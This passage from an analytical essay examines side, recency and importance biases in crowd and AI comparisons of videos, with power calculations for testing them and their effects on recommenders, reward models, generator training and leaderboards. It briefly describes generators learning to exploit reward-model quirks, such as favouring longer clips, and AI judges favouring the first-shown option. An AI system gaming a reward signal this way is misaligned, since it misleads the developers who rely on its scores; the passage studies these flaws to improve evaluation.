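The software would choose the pairs, the viewing order and the sides at random, each independently. YouTube Comedy Slam, the source of Shetty's dataset, randomized sides on a public website, so this is practical on a large scale. Researchers would compare the overall verdict across all four formats and leave the separate answers out of the main test. Otherwise, they would be comparing one answer with an average of several, and couldn't tell whether the questions had changed anyone's opinion.

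If the criteria help judges think, the left-position effect should be smaller with criteria first than with the overall question alone. If it is just as small after a pause without criteria, the extra time probably caused the reduction, and a countdown would take less work than nine more questions. The overall-first format tests whether judges watch more carefully when they know from earlier pairs that detailed questions are coming, which would improve their first verdict before they answer any criteria for that pair.

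Suppose the left clip wins 55% of close contests when judges answer only the overall question, and 52.5% when they answer the criteria first. Between equally good clips, this means that b has fallen by half, from 0.2 to 0.1. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of independent comparisons needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.525 × 0.475) / (0.55 − 0.525)²

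or about 6,200. If a judge needs ten seconds to watch two short clips playing together and ten seconds per answer, that takes about 34 hours of work for the overall-only group. With nine criteria as well, it takes about 190 hours. Playing the clips one after the other, as a test of viewing order requires, would take longer.

In August 2023, Tournesol contributors were making more than 2,000 new comparisons a week. At that pace, collecting two groups of this size would take about six weeks. The platform would have to assign the format after a contributor had picked a pair, or choose the pair itself. To choose pairs, it could use the suggestions that Hoang and colleagues considered, if they were random, although contributors might not have watched both videos.

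The figure of 6,200 holds only if every comparison is independent, which is unrealistic when each judge makes many. If judges' shares of left choices vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, two answers from the same judge have a correlation of about 0.04. Each group then needs about 11,000 comparisons if 550 people make 20 each, or about 31,000 if 310 people make 100 each, so recruiting more judges is usually better than asking the same ones for more answers. On Tournesol, where a few contributors have supplied much of the data, six weeks would probably be far too short.

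Having every judge use both formats, on different pairs and in random order, would be more efficient. Each judge's usual preference for one side would then cancel out, and about 6,000 comparisons per format (300 judges making 20 in each) would be enough if the format affected everyone equally. But judges who have just answered questions about reliability and clarity may keep thinking about them when they return to the overall question, which would make the two formats look more alike than they are. Researchers could check for this by separately analyzing the comparisons each judge made in their first format, though with less data.

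The experiment is practical only if the judges start with a noticeable bias. Microsoft's experienced judges chose the left side about 50.5% of the time, and detecting a fall to 50.25% would take about 630,000 independent comparisons per group. Researchers would do better to recruit inexperienced judges and use clips of similar quality. They should not rely on identical clips, because the criteria are supposed to work by helping judges find real differences.

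The same votes can test the recency effect, because the software randomises viewing order independently of side. If the clip seen last also wins 55% of the time, detecting a fall to 52.5% requires the same 6,200 comparisons per group. However, the effect might grow, because detailed questions about the first clip rely more on memory. Short clips would hardly test this, so part of the experiment would need longer videos or a delay between them.

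To test the importance effect, the researchers could reuse the neutral sentence about importance or clarity, which moved video A's share of the votes between 46.9% and 53.1% in the malaria and zips example. If answering questions about the criteria first makes judges rely less on whatever caught their attention, the sentence should influence their votes less. Detecting whether its influence fell by half would take about 8,000 independent votes for each combination of sentence and format, or 32,000 in total.

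A list of criteria may also have an importance effect of its own. Four of Tournesol's nine optional criteria (clear, layman-friendly, engaging and entertaining) are largely about presentation, while only one is directly about reliability. A judge who reaches an overall verdict by counting how many criteria each video won would give presentation about four times as much weight as reliability. Researchers could test for this effect by giving some judges a list with more questions about accuracy and others a list with more about presentation, then comparing their overall verdicts on the same pairs.

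Dropouts could make the longer questionnaire appear to reduce bias when it doesn't. Suppose again that half the judges are careful, with b = 0.1, and half are hurried, with b = 0.3. Between equal clips, the left one wins 55% of their combined votes. If all the hurried judges assigned the longer questionnaire abandon it, the left share in that group falls to 52.5%, although no judge has become less biased. A short warm-up with only the overall question, before the software assigns the formats, would show whether the judges who later dropped out had chosen the left clip more often.

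Tired judges could produce the same figures. If judges guess at random in half of their overall verdicts after a long list of criteria, the left share also falls from 55% to 52.5%. To detect this, researchers could include some pairs in which one clip is a deliberately worsened copy of the other, for example with muddled narration. If the original wins 73% of the time when judges answer only the overall question but 62% when they answer the criteria first, the smaller left-position effect is a sign of more guessing.

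## What the biases do to AI systems trained or tested on crowd comparisons

Developers use crowd comparisons to score videos for recommenders, to fit reward models for training video generators, and to rank those generators on leaderboards. In each case, the harm from a bias depends largely on whether the bias correlates with the content of the videos.

If the software puts videos on random sides, a preference for the left mostly moves the scores slightly closer together, so it takes more votes to separate two close videos. In the earlier example, a true lead of 1 came out as 0.94. A bias tied to content helps the same videos every time, so it raises their quality scores.

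Raters' preference for one side of the screen is harmless only if each clip's side is chosen at random. If a company always shows its new generator's clips on the right, a preference for the left will consistently count against that generator.

### A recommender's scores

Suppose people always judge video A right after watching it, but watched the videos they compare it with days earlier. The videos are equally good, but recency adds 0.3 to A's Bradley–Terry score. A then wins 57.4% of its comparisons, and the fitted model gives it a lead of about 0.3. As with any bias, more votes don't remove it. After 10,000 votes, the standard error of the lead is down to 0.02, but the lead is still about 0.3.

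On Tournesol's 21-step slider, an effect of this size would move the average answer by about one step. Even a shift this small can matter, because a recommender promotes only the videos near the top. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the recommender promotes the top 10%, adding 0.3 to a randomly chosen video's score raises its chance of promotion from 10% to 16%.

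Promotion can also sustain the bias. When the platform recommends A, more people watch it, and some compare it with an older video as soon as A ends. Their votes contain the same advantage, which stays at 0.3 however many votes A has.

To separate the recency effect of 0.3 from quality, researchers can collect some votes on A after a delay. If A wins 57.4% of the immediate comparisons and 50% of the delayed ones, about 700 votes of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without delayed votes, a statistical model can separate the two only by using an estimate of the recency effect from other videos.

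### Training a video generator

In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 prompts, generated four videos for each and had experts in aesthetics compare the results. The experts used 15 criteria to give separate verdicts on colour and lighting, on physical realism and sharpness, and on camera work. The researchers trained two reward models on about 19,000 of the resulting pairs and kept about 2,500 others as a benchmark. They then retrained Wan2.2, an open video generator, giving more weight to videos that the reward models scored highly. When experts compared its videos from before and after retraining, they saw an improvement in about 45% of cases.

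Many reward models score each video alone. They don't receive screen position as an input, so they can't learn to prefer the left, and when sides are assigned at random, the bias only adds noise to their training data. The two AesRM models instead take both videos at once, in a fixed order. If the human verdicts lean left and the left video always comes first in the input, such a model can learn to pick the first video when it detects little difference. Developers can remove that cue by training on every pair in both orders.

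Content-related biases get into either kind of model. Suppose an eight-second clip and a five-second clip start together and each play once. The longer clip always stops last. If stopping last adds 0.3 to its score, a reward model can learn that longer clips are better.

Training can then magnify the mistake. In one widely used formulation, the ideal result of training is a generator that produces each output with a probability proportional to

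original probability × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β lets the reward change the generator more. If the original generator made long and short clips equally often and equally well, an unearned reward of 0.3 for long clips would have this effect:

| β | Share of long clips after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 95% |

Real training only approaches this ideal, but the ideal case shows how a modest bias in the votes can become something the generator does nearly every time. The shrinkage caused by randomizing sides is much less serious, because multiplying every reward by 0.94 has the same effect as raising β by about 6%, which a developer can easily undo.

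An importance effect would affect the generator in the same way. If judges give striking light more weight than they would on reflection, the reward model will learn to reward striking light, and the generator will produce more of it. Separate verdicts, like those the AesRM experts gave, at least let a developer choose how much each one counts. Han and colleagues trained their reward models by giving one point for each of the three verdicts that matched the experts', so the three counted equally.

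Their results also show how far two reward models can disagree after learning from the same experts. AesRM-Base gives only the three verdicts, while AesRM-CoT first reasons through all 15 criteria. The researchers used AesRM-CoT to retrain a generator, then had both models compare it with the original. The retrained generator's wins exceeded its losses by 33.9% of all pairs when AesRM-CoT judged them, and by 1.4% when AesRM-Base did. A developer who tests a generator with the reward model that trained it may therefore measure little more than how well the generator has learned to score well with that model.

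### Human tests of video generators

*WorldJen*, described earlier, randomizes the sides for every pair to control for screen position. One annotator, a co-author of the study, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same verdict 89.7% of the time. Because the sides were random, about half the pairs should have been swapped on the second pass. If side had decided a fifth of the verdicts, about 10% would have changed for that reason alone, which would account for all the changes. As a rough limit, then, side can't have decided much more than a fifth of this annotator's verdicts, and it probably decided far fewer.

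Individual annotators' preferences can still affect the ranking when the videos are randomly assigned to sides of the screen. Three of the seven annotators cast 750 votes each, together 83% of the 2,696 votes.

*WorldJen* starts both clips together, so neither comes first, but their lengths can differ. Clips from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast last about eight seconds, and those from the other five generators last about five. When the voting buttons unlock after ten seconds, a five-second clip has just finished its second showing, while Veo's is two seconds into its second. Someone who votes at once has just seen the end of the other clip and the beginning of Veo's, whichever side of the screen Veo's is on.

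Nobody has measured whether Veo's extra three seconds help or hurt it. The researchers note that they could raise or lower quality, since Veo has longer to carry out the prompt but also longer to make mistakes. The effect could change which generator ranks first, because Veo leads the runner-up, Kling, by only 0.25 on the log-odds scale. An effect of 0.3 in Veo's favour would more than account for that lead, but not for its lead of 0.56 over the third-placed generator.

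To address the importance effect, the instructions direct annotators to judge how faithfully a clip follows the prompt, not how polished it looks, and to put the main action and its physics first, then the characters, then the background. This should make annotators' weights more alike, but the leaderboard then reflects the designers' priorities. Someone who mainly wants beautiful footage might rank the generators differently.

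*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* supplements comparisons with separate ratings of each clip's task completion, reasoning and visual quality. When the ratings clearly favour one clip, they override a conflicting comparison. Each clip received five annotations, which reduced random error.

An override can correct a verdict that was decided by screen position, but only when the ratings clearly differ. Close pairs, where position matters most, therefore keep most of their position bias, although letting annotators declare a tie may reduce it. The researchers also shuffled the clips before assigning them, which keeps the same clips from always coming last in a session but does not control which clip in a pair an annotator watches last.

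The override also changes the importance effect, though not always for the better. The comparison question asked which clip better completed the task and followed the prompt, while the rating averaged three scores, one of them for visual quality. Weighting the scores equally stops a judge from overvaluing whatever stands out, but it can also let visual quality outweigh the task. Suppose clip A scores 4 for task completion, 4 for reasoning and 2 for visual quality, and clip B scores 3, 4 and 5. A does the task better, but B has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.3. If that gap counts as clear, the override gives the win to B.

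### AI judges of video

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge videos, alongside people or instead of them. In *MEDit-Bench*, an AI judge compared edits by professional editors with edits by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each edit cut a long video down to a few minutes to convey a given message. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when the judge received it first, but only 20.2% when it came second.

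Half the difference between these results on the log-odds scale is a position effect of 0.80, which means the first of two equally good edits would win 69% of the time. The position effect for Microsoft's experienced human judges was 0.02. Three separate runs with the order unchanged agreed with one another on 83% to 87% of pairs, so repeating the test would have made the judge look reliable without exposing the bias.

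Averaged over both orders, the AI judge preferred Gemini's edits 62.1% of the time, while people preferred the human edits 56.7% of the time. When the human edit came first, the judge preferred it 55.6% of the time, so testing only that order would have made the judge appear to agree closely with people.

Screen position may have contributed to the human result. The study describes the human edit as Video A and Gemini's edit as Video B, and doesn't mention swapping their positions. If A was always on the left, a left-position effect of 0.27 would produce the same 56.7% even if the edits were equally good, and Microsoft's green-page test found an effect of 0.29 in untrained judges. People also rated the human edits higher on all five aspects in the study. The gap was largest for the order of the cuts and smallest for the smoothness of the transitions, so a uniform preference for A probably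 doesn't explain everything. Swapping the videos for half the evaluators would have shown how much position affected the result.

In the same study, evaluators chose an edit, rated both edits on the five aspects and then chose again. The human edits' share of choices went from 56.7% to 56.8%. The researchers conclude that thinking about specific aspects does not affect the overall preference. But the share would also barely change if similar numbers of people switched in each direction, and people who have already chosen may want to stand by their choice. If a preference for Video A contributed to the first result, the five ratings did not reduce it.

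Han and colleagues measured position bias as the share of pairs in which a reward model changed its choice when they swapped the videos. The table compares their two models with UniRM, a general-purpose reward model, on their own benchmark and on GenAI-Bench, which records ordinary people's preferences.

| Reward model | Their benchmark | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| AesRM-Base | 16.4% | 10.5% |
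| AesRM-CoT | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| UniRM | 29.9% | 10.4% |

The paper states that both AesRM models stay below 20%, which is wrong for AesRM-CoT. AesRM-CoT, which reasons through 15 criteria, was no less sensitive to order than AesRM-Base, although it was slightly more accurate (69.4% against 68.9%). The two models were also trained differently, so the criteria may not explain these results.

A model that favours neither position can still change its verdicts if it is guessing. Guessing may well be part of the problem here, because the share of changed verdicts fell by about six percentage points when the model was taught to recognise basic features, such as exposure and shot composition, before it learned to compare videos.

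Some tests avoid the problem by having the AI judge score each video alone. *WorldJen* had Gemini 3 Flash answer up to 160 questions about each clip and converted the scores into wins and losses. The resulting ranking of the six generators matched the human ranking exactly. This is not a very demanding test, because there were only six generators and some were far apart in quality. An advantage for longer clips could also have influenced both rankings.

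### Why people and models need separate tests

A correction estimated from AI judges may be wrong for people in direction as well as size. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, had three older and fairly small language models compare CVs and paint colours in both orders. The models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The researchers knew of no report that people's order preference also shifts with quality, but Koh's experiment with music, described earlier, found a shift in the opposite direction. People preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones.

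Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times, which would not work with people because they would remember it. All three models picked a colour almost entirely by its position when the randomness of their output was set to its minimum. This could mean that they had no preference between the colours or that position was overriding one. Yin and colleagues therefore raised the randomness and asked the same questions many times. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour pair, one colour won significantly more often across both orders, so position had been overriding a preference. With people, researchers have to show the two orders to different participants or leave a long gap between them.

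A leaderboard that mixes human and AI votes therefore needs a separate position term for each group. If the AI judges have a position effect of 0.8 and the people have none, a single shared term will be too small for the AI judges and too large for the people. This does little harm if each generator's clips appear equally often in each position, but if one generator's clips come first more often among the human votes, the shared term will wrongly attribute some of that generator's wins to position.

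### Superficial preferences

AI judges can also give more weight to superficial qualities, such as length and an authoritative tone, when they compare two answers directly than when they assess each answer alone. One remedy is to have the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. The separate reflections that Chang and colleagues tested work in much the same way.

A leaderboard can still be accurate when its judges have superficial preferences. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt used five AI judges to rank language models by pairwise comparison on questions with known answers. On all five benchmarks, the rankings closely matched those based on the share of correct answers, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. The judges relied on superficial cues in the roughly 60% of pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. In these pairs, for example,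 repetitive text lowered an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but it had no effect when only one answer was right.

That is reassuring for video tasks with a correct solution, such as guiding a dot through a maze, but less so for aesthetics, where neither clip is simply right. Superficial cues could influence most aesthetic verdicts, and a reward model trained on those verdicts would learn those cues.

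### What a dataset should record

Analysts can correct a bias later only if the dataset contains the right details. Five are especially useful:

| Detail | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Which video was on the left, whichever won | Estimating the left-position effect |
| Viewing order | Which video the judge saw last, with clip lengths and replays | Separating recency from side |
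| Delay | The time from the end of each video to the answer | Testing whether recency fades or grows |
| Criteria shown | The exact questions and instructions, their order and any skipped answers | Comparing verdicts given with and without the criteria |
| Judge identity | A lasting pseudonym, or the exact version and settings of an AI model | Allowing for personal habits and repeated answers |

Existing datasets include only some of these details. YouTube Comedy Slam records the side each clip appeared on but not who voted. *WorldJen* stores the annotator, the prompt, the two generators, the winner, the loser and the confidence level, but has no separate field for side. An analyst can recover the side only if the column for the first generator always refers to the clip on the left. The public version of *WorldJen* replaces email addresses with labels from A1 to A7, which protects the annotators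 and still lets an analyst group each person's votes. It also omits the time of each vote, so analysts cannot check whether annotators voted differently as they grew tired. Publishing the order of votes within each session would allow that check without revealing when anyone was online.

Recording the delay between viewing and voting helps an analyst measure its effect only if the delay varies. If every judge voted straight after viewing, the analyst can see that the timing may have biased the votes but has no later votes to compare them with. The study's designers have to build in the variation, for instance by asking a random tenth of judges to answer a day later.

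The exact version of an AI judge matters because companies update or withdraw their models. *MEDit-Bench* names Gemini 3 Pro as the judge in one place, Gemini 3.5 Flash in another and Gemini 3.5 Pro in a third. Its main results list a win rate of 72.8% for Gemini 3 Pro's edits, counting only pairs that they won in both orders. The verdicts described above would allow at most 44.4%, because that is how often Gemini's edits won when they came second. The two figures may come from different judges, but a reader can't tell without a record of which model gave each verdict.
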